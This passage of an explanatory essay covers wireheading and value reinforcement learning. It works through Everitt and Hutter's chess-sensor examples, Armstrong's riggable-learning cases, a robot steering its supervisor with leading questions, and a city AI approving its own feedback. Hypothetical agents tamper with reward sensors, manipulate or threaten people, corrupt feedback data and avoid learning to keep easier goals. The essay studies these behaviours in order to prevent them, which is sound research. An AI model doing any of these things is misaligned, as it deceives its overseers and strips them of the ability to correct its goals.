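# How an agent that treats reward as evidence about utility can still corrupt its goals

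## Reward as evidence about an unknown utility function

Reinforcement learning is a way to build an agent that acts to collect reward, a number that an outside evaluator (a person or a program) sends it after it acts. The evaluator gives high numbers to good results and low numbers to bad ones, and nobody has to specify in advance what a good result is. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the problem with this approach using an agent that plays chess and gets a reward of 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. A moderately capable agent can raise its reward only by playing better, but a much more capable one can also modify its own sensor to report a win whatever happens on the board. Because the agent seeks only reward and both methods produce the same reward, it has no reason to prefer winning the game to modifying the sensor.

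Wireheading is gaining reward, or apparent utility, by corrupting the signals or processes that measure it instead of by improving the world. The word goes back to an experiment that Olds and Milner (1954) described in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to those rats and classifies wireheading as the kind of reward hacking that interferes with the measurement itself. An agent that exploits a loophole in a badly written scoring rule but leaves the scoring apparatus alone is reward hacking without wireheading.

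One family of proposals tries to remove the agent's motive to forge rewards. The agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world according to how much the designer wants that state. It tries to make the value of this function high, rather than the reward itself. Such an agent can still have a use for forged rewards, even though they are only false evidence about the function, for reasons that depend on the details of the design.

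### Three designs and what each asks of its designer

Much of this literature grew out of AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, initially gives simpler ones exponentially more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. No one could run AIXI, because it needs infinite computing power and a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop (Heinisch, *Universal agents and utility functions*). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists extensions of AIXI for studying goal alignment, self-modification and the modification of observations, all of which bear on wireheading.

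Agents in this tradition are model-based, meaning that they plan with an explicit model of the environment. The chess agent can therefore foresee that the trick with the sensor would work, without having to discover it by trial and error. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, concede that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian. They study the ideal case anyway because it has a consistent theory of learning and because, they argue, any intelligent agent has an incentive to get closer to it.

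The simplest design is the **reward maximiser**, which picks the action with the highest expected reward. The designer only has to give reward in proportion to how satisfied he or she is. This design also gives the agent the clearest motive to cheat. Heinisch imagines an AIXI agent that gets its reward whenever Bob pushes a button. A sufficiently smart agent will work out that it can threaten, deceive or replace Bob. If a box computes the reward instead, the agent may be able to reprogram it. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter treat this as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

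The **fixed-utility agent** has a built-in utility function u, which maps states of the environment to numbers, and it picks the action with the highest expected u. For chess, the function could give 1 to winning positions and -1 to losing ones. Reward plays no part in the choice, which is why Hibbard argued in 2012 that such an agent does not wirehead. Everitt and Hutter compare this agent with a reward maximiser using Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world. Only the reward maximiser would choose to enter the machine.

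This design requires someone to write u, which is easy enough for chess and very hard for a goal like making humans happy. Because the agent evaluates u, u also has to work on the agent's internal representation of the state. If that representation sits in a neural network, the designers may not be able to read it, let alone write a function over it. Heinisch calls the task strictly harder than specifying rewards, because a designer can always recast a reward scheme as a utility function but must know a utility function ahead of time. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from reward to a wide class of utility functions over histories, and they believe they are the first to do so rigorously. Their mathematics describes how an agent would pursue a given utility function, but the designer still has to find that function.

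Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed the **value learner** as an alternative to an agent with a fixed utility function. It also maximises utility, but it is uncertain which utility function is right. LessWrong's *value learning* page describes it as a utility maximiser comparable to AIXI that considers all possible utility functions and weights them by their Bayesian probabilities. Instead of writing down the utility function, the designer must write down a rule for learning it, which assigns a probability to each candidate function given what the agent has observed.

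Whether a value learner is easy to control and whether it avoids wireheading then depend on that rule, and Everitt and Hutter answer "depends" to both questions when they compare the designs. They found several existing suggestions, including Dewey's, speculative or vague. They propose value reinforcement learning (VRL), a concrete value learner that uses ordinary reward as its evidence.

### The one-step model

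VRL in its original form covers a single action and a single reward. Things happen in this order:

1. The agent takes an action a.
2. The action leads to a state s of the environment. The state takes in the chess board, the rest of the world and also the agent's own sensors.
3. An evaluator looks at the state and assigns it the inner reward u*(s). Here u* is the true utility function, the one that the designer wants maximised and the agent does not know. In chess the evaluator could be a referee who assigns 1 if the agent has won, -1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise.
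4. The inner reward passes through the self-delusion function d_s, which maps inner reward to observed reward in state s.
5. The agent receives the observed reward r = d_s(u*(s)).

If nothing has interfered with the channel, d_s is the identity map and r equals u*(s). If the agent has set its sensor to always report "win", d_s maps -1, 0 and 1 all to 1. Other distortions are possible, such as swapping 1 and -1.

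The distortion d_s is part of the state, and the agent influences the state through its action. The agent may therefore also influence which distortion it ends up with, which is how tampering enters the model. For worked examples, it helps to split the state into d_s and an inner state, which holds the board and the rest of the world. An action then amounts to choosing a pair, such as "lose the game and leave the sensor alone" or "lose the game and make the sensor always read 1".

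The model is deliberately simple. It defines the inner reward as the true utility of the state, so its evaluator never makes a mistake. If the agent has fooled Heinisch's Bob into pushing the button, d_s has to include that error too, as another way the reward the agent receives can differ from the inner reward. The model also has only one step, so the agent never gets to act on what it has learned. Everitt and Hutter name the extension to many steps as the natural next piece of work.

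### Two sets of beliefs

The agent in this model holds two probability distributions, and much of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

The predictive belief B is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of observing reward r in that state. Any model-based reinforcement learner has something like this. B is already enough to write down two of the designs. The reward maximiser picks the action with the highest value of

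V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r, summed over s and r,

and the agent with a fixed function u picks the action with the highest value of

V_u(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s), summed over s.

Of the two formulas, only the reward maximiser's contains the observed reward r. It adds up r, so an action that almost certainly leads to a state where the sensor always reads 1 gets the best possible score.

The utility belief C is about what is worth having. It starts as a prior C(u) over a class of candidate utility functions, and the agent updates it on reward. The update needs a likelihood, meaning the probability of a given reward in state s if u were the true function. Everitt and Hutter use the simplest one there is: C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives

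C(u | s, r) = C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s),

where C(r | s) is the sum of C(u′) C(r | s, u′) over all the candidates u′. In words: strike out every candidate that disagrees with the reward, and scale up those that remain until their probabilities add to 1.

The likelihood in this rule is correct for the inner reward, because if u is the true utility function, the evaluator assigns u(s) to state s with certainty. But the agent observes only r, which is the inner reward after d_s has been applied, and the rule uses r in place of the inner reward without accounting for d_s. **The agent therefore treats every observed reward as the inner reward**, even one from a sensor it has itself fixed in place. Everitt and Hutter make this substitution openly and defend it only later in their paper, partly by restricting what the agent may do and partly by assuming that rewards arrive undistorted unless the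 agent deliberately tampers with them.

B and C can differ for the same reward, because B predicts the reward the agent will receive in a state and C estimates the state's true utility. Suppose the sensor always reads 1 in state s, and the agent can predict this perfectly. Then B(1 | s) = 1, but C(1 | s) is the share of the agent's prior belief on utility functions that give s a utility of 1. With three possible rewards and no idea which positions are good, that share would be 1/3.

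The VRL agent uses both. It values an action at

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s), summed over s, r and u.

To evaluate an action, the agent considers each state the action might produce and each reward it might then see. It works out what it would believe about the utility function after seeing that reward, and scores the state by those beliefs. It then averages the scores over rewards using B.

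### One honest update

A small example from Everitt and Hutter shows the machinery at work. The chess agent can reach two inner states, a neutral one and one in which it loses the game. The possible rewards are -1, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate utility functions:

| | Neutral state | Losing state | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | -1 | 2/3 |
| u2 | 0 | +1 | 1/3 |

The true utility function is u1, the ordinary one, under which losing is bad. Under the alternative, u2, losing is good, as it would be if the agent's owner wanted it to let a child win. The agent thinks u1 is more likely but is not certain.

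Suppose that the agent loses with its sensor intact. The referee assigns -1, d_s is the identity map, and the agent observes r = -1. Under u1 the losing state is worth -1, so the likelihood of this reward is 1. Under u2 it is worth +1, so the likelihood is 0. The denominator is

C(-1 | losing) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3,

and the posterior probabilities are

C(u1 | losing, -1) = (2/3 × 1) / (2/3) = 1,
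C(u2 | losing, -1) = (1/3 × 0) / (2/3) = 0.

Before the reward, the agent's best estimate of the utility of losing was 2/3 × (-1) + 1/3 × 1 = -1/3. A single honest reward has changed that estimate to the correct value, -1.

The agent learns nothing from the neutral state, because both utility functions predict a reward of 0 there. Both likelihoods are 1, so the probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3. What the agent can learn therefore depends on which states it visits, even when the reward signal is perfectly accurate.

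The update also makes no allowance for noise. Every likelihood is 1 or 0, so one contrary reward permanently rules out a candidate. A reward of 0 in the losing state would contradict both candidates, making the denominator zero and the update undefined.

The baseline is the value of losing with the sensor intact. Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree wherever the channel is undistorted, so the agent expects a loss to bring a reward of -1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. After a reward of -1, it would be sure of u1 and would score the state at -1. After a reward of +1, it would be sure of u2 and would score the state at +1. The expected value of losing is therefore -1/3. The neutral state has a value of 0, so the agent prefers not to lose, which is what its designer would want given how little it knows.

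### Why the design was attractive

VRL seemed to offer the convenience of reinforcement learning together with the aims of a utility maximiser. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the person in charge sends reward according to how good the results are. Nobody has to write out a utility function, so people can train the agent towards a goal they can recognise but not define. The rewards still shape a preference over states of the world, which was the appeal of the fixed-utility agent.

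The designer has to supply only the predictive belief B, which a model-based reinforcement learner needs anyway, and a prior C(u) over candidate utility functions that fits with B. Everitt and Hutter stress that the designer does not have to predict which sequences of limb movements might subvert a sensor, a prediction that is typically very hard to get right. The designer also does not have to search an opaque network for the agent's own belief about whether it has tampered with anything.

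The same equations apply when r is any signal that carries evidence about value, not only reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers what people want from what they do, so r is a human action and the likelihood is the probability that a person with utility function u would act that way in state s. In a form of apprenticeship learning, the agent asks a person what to do, and r is the recommendation. Everitt and Hutter expect all of these methods to share the same weakness, because a learner that depends on a signal may manipulate it to learn an easier utility function. They therefore claim to prevent wireheading only for a VRL agent whose choice of actions they restrict, since without the restriction V(a) equals the expected reward.

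## Why reading reward as evidence does not by itself remove the incentive

Everitt and Hutter prove that when nothing restricts the VRL agent's choice of actions, it ranks them exactly as a reward maximiser would.

### The sum over utility functions gives back the reward

The agent values an action at

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s), summed over s, r and u.

The proof (Lemma 27 in the paper) concerns the sum over u.

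1. The factors B(s | a) and B(r | s) do not depend on u, so they move outside that sum. What stays inside is Σ C(u | s, r) u(s), the utility the agent will expect state s to have once it has seen reward r.
2. The likelihood C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. The posterior C(u | s, r) is therefore 0 for every candidate that disagrees with the reward, and only candidates with u(s) = r still contribute.
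3. For all of these candidates u(s) is the same number, r, so it also moves outside. This leaves r × Σ C(u | s, r).
4. The posterior probabilities of the surviving candidates add up to 1, so the whole sum equals r.

Putting r back into the formula gives V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r, which is the reward maximiser's formula.

The update makes the agent's estimate of utility agree with any reward it sees, so an agent that can choose which rewards it sees can also choose its estimate.

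The prior C(u) no longer appears in the result. A designer could put 99.9999% of the prior on the correct utility function and the agent would still rank its actions the same way, provided at least one candidate utility function fits each reward the agent might see.

The all-or-nothing likelihood simplifies the algebra, but allowing for some error in the reward does little to remove the incentive. Everitt and Hutter do not work through this case, but their chess example can be extended to cover it. The prior is 2/3 on u1 (losing is worth -1) and 1/3 on u2 (losing is worth 1). If the agent assumes that the referee scores a lost game wrongly one time in ten, a reward of 1 after a loss has a likelihood of 0.9 under u2 and 0.1 under u1, which gives u2 a posterior probability of 9/11. The agent would then value the loss at 9/11 - 2/11 = 7/11, or about 0.64. That is less than 1 but more than the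 0 it can get from the neutral state. The allowance for error has little effect because it is the same whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor.

### Losing on purpose

Everitt and Hutter's Example 18 uses the same two candidates. The agent knows it has full control over the inner state and the sensor. It can lose the game and fix the sensor to always read 1.

The agent predicts the result of this action with certainty: B gives probability 1 to the losing state and probability 1 to a reward of 1. It then works out what it would believe after seeing that reward:

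C(u2 | losing, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1,
C(u1 | losing, 1) = (2/3 × 0) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 0.

Finally, it scores the losing state by those beliefs:

V = 0 × (-1) + 1 × 1 = 1.

Honest play is worth only 0 in the neutral state and -1/3 after a loss, so the agent breaks its sensor and deliberately loses the game. Because the designer's real preferences are u1, the designer gets -1, the worst result available.

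A reward maximiser would do just as well by rigging the sensor and leaving the game in the neutral state. The VRL agent loses the game instead because it cannot use a forged 1 in the neutral state. Neither candidate utility function gives that state a utility of 1, so Bayes' rule could not update on the reward. The agent has to bring about a state that some candidate rates highly and then forge the reward that singles out that candidate. With a richer set of candidates, it would have more choice about where to do this. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading, since the agent arranges its evidence to favour a less likely utility function that is easier to satisfy.

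### How much corruption is worth to the agent

Everitt and Hutter do not give a formula for the size of this incentive, but one follows from their lemma. By the lemma, reaching state s is worth Σ B(r | s) r to the agent, which is the reward it expects to observe there. If the channel were intact, B(r | s) would equal C(r | s), and the same sum would become

Σ C(r | s) r = Σ C(u) u(s),

because C(r | s) is just the total prior probability of the candidates with u(s) = r. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the state under the agent's present beliefs. The gain from corruption in state s is the difference:

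gain(s) = Σ B(r | s) r - Σ C(u) u(s).

For the thrown game with the sensor fixed at 1, the expected observed reward is 1 and the expected utility is -1/3, so the gain is 1 - (-1/3) = 4/3.

The value of any action is then the expected utility of the states it leads to plus the expected gain from corruption in those states. Throwing the game lowers expected utility by 1/3 compared with neutral play but adds a gain of 4/3 from corruption, so its total value is 1 higher.

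The gain can also be negative. If the sensor were stuck at -1 in the losing state, the gain would be -1 + 1/3 = -2/3, so the agent would have a reason to avoid that kind of damage. An agent that protects its sensor from faults that lower its reward may still introduce a fault that raises it.

Making the agent more confident in the right utility function increases its gain from the corrupt action. With 99% of the prior on u1, the expected utility of losing falls to -0.98, while the corrupt action is still worth 1, so the gain rises from 4/3 to 1.98.

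### The agent predicts with B and learns with C

The agent in Example 18 correctly predicts that the sensor will read 1 whatever happens on the board, so B(1 | s) = 1. Since the reading would be 1 whichever utility function were true, it carries no information about which one is true.

The agent still updates as if the reading were informative, because the update uses C, which assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a reward of 1 in the losing state. B and C agree wherever the channel is intact, so the problem arises only in corrupted states. Everitt and Hutter's remedy, the consistency test, therefore rules out actions that lead to states where B and C disagree.

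A simpler repair would be to score actions by the agent's present beliefs, C(u), and ignore what it will believe later. The agent would then gain nothing by forging a reward, but it would also have no reason to learn. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent that always used its current estimate would want its future selves to keep that estimate, and might even remove its ability to learn.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that does not know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, can produce either one cake or three deaths, and can ask its programmers which is right. If it asks, it will make one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. It currently gives cakes and deaths a weight of 1/2 each, so it values asking at 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.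 If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

If the agent judges each outcome by the values it will hold at that point, asking becomes worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. The VRL formula scores states by the posterior, C(u | s, r), for the same reason. This makes learning worthwhile, but it also gives the agent a reason to care what the posterior will be. For example, if Armstrong's agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, for one cake, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it again avoids the question.

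### What a single joint model would change

The agent could instead use one probability distribution for both predicting and learning. Everitt and Hutter write one down in an appendix. With i for the inner reward, it is

P(u, s, i, r | a) = C(u) B(s | a) C(i | s, u) B(r | s, i).

The last factor, B(r | s, i), is new. It is the probability of observing r in state s when the evaluator has assigned the inner reward i, so it describes how the channel changes the signal. If the sensor works, B is 1 when r = i and 0 otherwise, and the agent learns just as before. If the sensor always reads 1, B is 1 for r = 1 whatever i is.

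Now take the thrown game again. Under u1 the inner reward is -1 and the sensor turns it into 1. Under u2 the inner reward is 1 and the sensor leaves it at 1. The observed reward has a likelihood of 1 either way, so

P(u1 | losing, 1) = (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1) = 2/3,
P(u2 | losing, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

Tampering with the sensor gains the agent nothing, because the posterior is the same as the prior. The agent values the deliberately lost game at 2/3 × (-1) + 1/3 × 1 = -1/3, the same as if it had lost without tampering, and it prefers the neutral state.

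Everitt and Hutter think that an agent built on this model would probably solve the wireheading problem directly, because it could maximise the expected inner reward, provided that the candidate utility functions place no value on the sensor reading itself. They do not adopt the design because someone would have to specify B(r | s, i) correctly, stating what has happened to the sensor in every state the agent might reach, and they fear that this will be too hard in most settings.

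### Conservation of expected evidence

The joint model works because of a general rule of probability. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states it as follows: the average of the posterior probability, taken over everything one might observe, must equal the prior. For a hypothesis h and an observation that will turn out to be either o or not-o,

P(h) = P(h | o) P(o) + P(h | not-o) P(not-o).

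The two terms on the right are the joint probabilities P(h and o) and P(h and not-o), which together cover every way h could be true. An investigator can expect to become more certain about whether h is true, but cannot expect the probability of h to rise. If one result would raise that probability, some other result must lower it.

An honest loss satisfies the rule. It has a 2/3 chance of lowering the probability of u2 to 0 and a 1/3 chance of raising it to 1, which averages to the prior of 1/3. The original VRL agent breaks the rule when it tampers with its sensor, because it can know in advance that the probability of u2 will rise from 1/3 to 1. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk inside should tell you that it is there, but deciding to look should not. The self-deluding agent is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front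 of their eyes.

Armstrong applies the rule to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics", meaning that no action should change the expected probability that any given utility function is the correct one. In a comment on Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), Ryan Carey noted that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same condition under the name "Weak Desire Reflection".

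Yudkowsky writes that no plan lets you "legitimately expect" to become more confident, on average, in "a fixed proposition". This rule protects a Bayesian agent's goals only under several conditions. If they don't hold, the agent may still be able to manipulate its own beliefs about value.

The probabilities of the observations and the posteriors that follow from them must come from the same joint distribution. The original VRL agent violates this condition because it averages using B(r | s) but computes its posteriors from C, so the weighted posteriors no longer add up to the prior.

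The utility function must already be a fact that the agent can learn about but that its actions cannot change. The one-step VRL model assumes this, since u* exists before the agent acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong when the assumption fails. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success is worth 10 if the child wants to be a banker and 1 if the child wants to be a doctor.

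If the parents are certain to agree, the child can only discover an answer that already exists. But if the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. To get the easier goal, the child would ask its mother even if doing so lost it 1 point under both goals, because 10 - 1 = 9 points as a banker is still better than 1 as a doctor.

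The same set-up can also make an agent avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues built it as a small grid world and trained agents in it with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its goal stayed evenly split until it asked them. It went for the money without asking. This scored 4.9 under its split goal but -0.1 under the correct one.

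Keeping the average probability of each reward function constant does not guarantee that the goal is a fact independent of the agent's actions. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The reward functions for a White win and a Black win each still have a probability of 1/2, which satisfies the averaging condition. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

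Armstrong had found a similar gap in 2015 and proposed a stronger condition, under which the expected probabilities must stay the same given any fact, such as which side the agent is playing. He was not sure how to build an agent that meets this condition, or whether it is too strict to be useful. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so preventing rigging conflicts in practice with human oversight.

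The proof assumes that after seeing o, the agent will give h the probability it now gives h conditional on o. This is true if the agent still uses Bayes' rule when the observation arrives. Armstrong connects the rule with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which roughly requires people who know their future probabilities to adopt them now. Following that principle would be a mistake for someone who expects to lose their memory or ability to reason before forming those future probabilities.

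An artificial agent may be able to cause this kind of change in itself. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter model agents that are part of their environment, so an action can alter the policy the agent follows at the next step. Conservation of expected evidence is a property of Bayesian updating, so it cannot prevent an agent from replacing Bayesian updating with something else.

**A correct account of the channel.** The average in the rule uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the sensor is stuck at 1 but the agent believes it is working. Before losing a game, the agent expects its posterior probability for u2 to average 1/3, as the rule requires. But it will see a 1 every time and become certain of u2. Its beliefs are coherent and it has not planned any deception, yet an outside observer could have predicted which way its beliefs would move. Corrupt-reward decision processes,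 which formally separate true reward from observed reward, deal with this kind of error.

The agent must also be able to tell what evidence it has received. Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* discusses the view that evidence can fail to reveal what one's total evidence is. Gallow reports, from work by Salow, that on this view someone who updates by the usual Bayesian rule can design an experiment guaranteed to make them more confident.

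The routes to wireheading differ in which part of the formula they act on and which of these conditions they break:

| Route | What it acts on | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or shaping the evidence | The data that reach the utility belief C, or a reward predictor kept separate from the planner | The utility function is already a fact |
| Altering the reward signal | The observed reward r, through the distortion d_s | One joint model for predicting and learning |
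| Falsifying the observations that describe the world | The state s at which the agent evaluates u(s) | A correct account of the channel that carries observations |
| Changing the process that updates beliefs | The rule that turns C(u) into a posterior | An intact updating process |
| Acting on a false model of the reward channel | The agent's estimate of how inner reward becomes observed reward | A correct account of the channel that carries reward |

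## Choosing or shaping the evidence

An agent that learns its goal from people can bias what it learns without tampering with any equipment. Armstrong lists ways a capable agent could steer the answers if it learns by asking questions. It could ask whoever is likely to give the convenient answer, or wait until that person is tired. It could word the question ambiguously. If it generalises from simple cases, it could choose the cases. For example, most people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the choices are formally quite similar. The agent could therefore present whichever version leads to the rule it would rather follow. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone.

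The microphone and the log file work properly throughout, and the agent receives exactly the answer the person gave, so an engineer inspecting the sensors would find no fault.

Everitt and Hutter describe a blunter method in a 2018 report. They imagine a city that hands control of its water, traffic and public funding to an AI, which learns what residents want from feedback they submit on a web page. While testing improvements to the page, the AI discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It soon approves all of its own actions, including the action of approving its own actions. The web form still records every entry correctly, but the residents' feedback has less and less influence on what the AI learns.

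### Pencils or paperclips

Everitt and Hutter usually split such an agent into two parts. A reward predictor turns data from humans, such as answers or demonstrations, into an estimate of the reward function. A planner then looks for actions that the predictor will rate highly. In one of their hypothetical cases, a robot that can make paperclips more easily than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question that is very likely to get the answer "paperclips".

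The original case has no numbers, but some invented ones show what the robot stands to gain. Suppose the robot thinks the supervisor wants either pencils, with probability 0.7, or paperclips, with probability 0.3. The right product is worth 4 if it is pencils and 10 if it is paperclips, because the robot can make many more paperclips. The wrong product is worth 0.

If the robot asks nothing, it values making pencils at 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and paperclips at 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it makes paperclips. If it asks a neutral question and gets an honest answer, it can make the right product every time, which is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8.

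Now suppose that the leading question always gets the answer "paperclips". A naive predictor treats this answer as proof that the supervisor wants paperclips, so it rates the resulting batch at 10. The planner can foresee this, and since 10 is more than 5.8, it asks the leading question. A better predictor would take into account that the supervisor was going to say "paperclips" in any case. It would leave the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3 and rate the batch at 3, as if the robot had asked nothing.

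The better predictor's figure is the accurate one. Seven times out of ten the supervisor wanted pencils and gets a box of useless paperclips.

The obvious remedy is a more intelligent reward predictor, but it has to keep up as the agent improves. Everitt and Hutter point out that a self-improving agent is likely to increase only its own intelligence, not its reward predictor's. A predictor that detects the robot's first leading question may therefore miss a subtler one later.

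### Direct and indirect incentives

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two kinds of data-corruption incentive. The incentive is direct if an agent prefers to corrupt the data because the corrupted data will raise its evaluation, and indirect if the agent prefers a data-corrupting policy for some other reason.

Their formal definition of a direct incentive compares two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, in every possible environment and for every possible true reward function. The policies differ only in the data that reach the predictor. If the agent values them differently, the data must be the reason, so the agent has a direct incentive.

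To apply this to the robot, hold production fixed: the robot will make paperclips whatever it hears, and the wording of the question affects nothing except the data. With the naive predictor, a neutral question gets the answer "pencils" seven times out of ten, and the predictor then rates the paperclips at 0. The other three times it rates them at 10, for an average of 3. With the leading question it always rates them at 10. The robot produces the same paperclips in both cases, so the extra 7 comes entirely from the data. With the better predictor both policies are worth 3, and there is no direct incentive. (The neutral question was worth 5.8 earlier because the robot could act on the answer, and this comparison deliberately leaves that benefit out.)

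Everitt and Hutter also construct an extreme case, in which the predictor works like a database. It stores the rewards that people report for particular histories and retrieves them for the planner. The true reward is always below 1/2. With a discount factor of γ, which makes later rewards count for less, an honest policy is worth at most 1/(2(1 - γ)). A policy that keeps inserting a record that gives its current history a reward of 1 is worth 1/(1 - γ). For γ = 0.9, the honest policy is worth at most 5 and the record-inserting policy is worth 10.

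No one would build a predictor this easy to mislead, and a realistic one might penalise the first attempts. Everitt and Hutter still expect that a long, systematic stream of false data would eventually mislead most practical predictors, and that the later rewards would often outweigh the early penalties. Making the predictor learn more slowly would help, but it would also delay its response to genuine corrections.

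An indirect incentive doesn't require the predictor to make a mistake. Suppose the robot has to ask one question before it starts work, and the leading question saves time worth an extra 3. Even with the better predictor, the leading question is now worth 3 + 3 = 6 and the neutral one 5.8. The robot asks the leading question to save time, and the supervisor loses the chance to say what he or she wants.

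Everitt and Hutter consider an indirect incentive dangerous mainly when the corruption reinforces itself. Their example is an action that corrupts the next batch of data so that the data assign the maximum reward to taking the same action again. An agent that takes this action once, perhaps by accident, then has a reason to take it forever. If the corruption isn't self-reinforcing, the agent will eventually do something else, and people can then use the uncorrupted channel to correct the predictor. Decoupled data, which is feedback about situations other than the agent's current one, can discourage the agent from starting the loop. But they add that one can always define a more destructive action that also overwrites enough of those data.

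### Three ways to use feedback that has not arrived yet

A planner that simulates the future can also simulate the feedback it will get. Everitt and Hutter define three reward functions that use this simulated feedback differently. Here, h is a possible course of actions and observations, and RP(h | d) is the predictor's rating of h after training on data d.

The stationary reward function ignores future feedback:

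R_stat(h) = RP(h | d_past).

The dynamic reward function rates h as the predictor will rate it once the future feedback has come in:

R_dyn(h) = RP(h | d_past, d_future).

The counterfactual reward function uses the feedback d̃ that the agent would have received if it had followed some fixed default policy from the start:

R_count(h) = Σ P(d̃ | h, d_past, d_future, default policy) RP(h | d̃), summed over d̃.

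The probability in this last formula takes account of everything the agent has seen. The agent still uses real feedback, but only as evidence of what the default feedback would have been.

For the robot, the three functions give these values:

| Reward function | No question | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, if the robot assumes its policy will not change | 3 | 3 | 3 |
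| Stationary, if the robot expects new data to change its policy | 3 | 2.86 | 3 |
| Dynamic, with the naive predictor | 3 | 5.8 | 10 |
| Counterfactual, if the default policy asks the neutral question | 3 | 5.8 | 3 |

**Stationary.** The robot judges everything by its present estimate, which rates paperclips at 3 and pencils at 2.8. It gains nothing from either a forced answer or an honest one. If it also foresees that an answer will change what it does, it has a reason to avoid honest answers. After a neutral question it would make pencils seven times out of ten, which it now values at 0.7 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.86, less than the 3 it assigns to always making paperclips. If someone made it ask a question, it would choose the leading one, because that question can't change its plans.

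Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend the stationary function only for agents that plan as if their present policy will not change. They prove that such agents have no direct incentive to corrupt the data. However, these agents fail to protect their goals from tampering by others. Their plans can also be inconsistent over time, because each new batch of data changes the function they are maximising.

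A stationary agent can even ignore something it knows. Suppose the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward predictor has no data on stealing yet. The agent is likely to steal anyway and stop only after people notice and correct the predictor.

An agent with the dynamic function might never start stealing, because it can foresee the correction. It plans consistently over time and values honest answers properly. But the same foresight lets it plan to get a convenient answer, and with the naive predictor it asks the leading question.

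Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual approach with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that *will* be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own and put it there. If it is told to maximise the one that *would have been* there if nobody had switched the agent on, replacing the message is pointless, because the replacement isn't evidence of what would have been there. Similarly, a robot whose default policy asks the neutral question gains nothing by asking the leading one. It still has a reason to ask the neutral question, because the answer tells it what it needs to know.

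Everitt and Hutter prove that this function also removes the direct incentive, even if the predictor isn't Bayesian. The agent's behavior then depends heavily on the default policy. If the default is to ask nothing, the simulated feedback is empty, and the robot goes on making paperclips even after the supervisor has told it to make pencils. If the default is to ask the leading question and the predictor is naive, the robot treats "paperclips" as the right answer whatever it does. Everitt and Hutter suggest a random or knowledge-seeking policy, hoping it would come across enough relevant feedback. The agent also has to simulate a second history and train the predictor on it, in principle at every step.

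Armstrong's 2015 paper takes a different approach, which is to pay the agent for any change in its goal. When new evidence replaces the utility function u with v, the agent's utility becomes

v - E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the change fails).

The correction subtracts the value the agent expects under v and adds the value it would have expected under u. For the robot, u is its present mixture, which is worth 3. After the answer "pencils" it would score 4 - 4 + 3 = 3, and after "paperclips" 10 - 10 + 3 = 3. Every question is then worth 3, so the robot has no reason to ask a leading question, but also no reason to ask an honest one. Armstrong notes that any added preference for learning would upset this balance. He also acknowledges that such an agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

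### Letting one set of beliefs do both jobs

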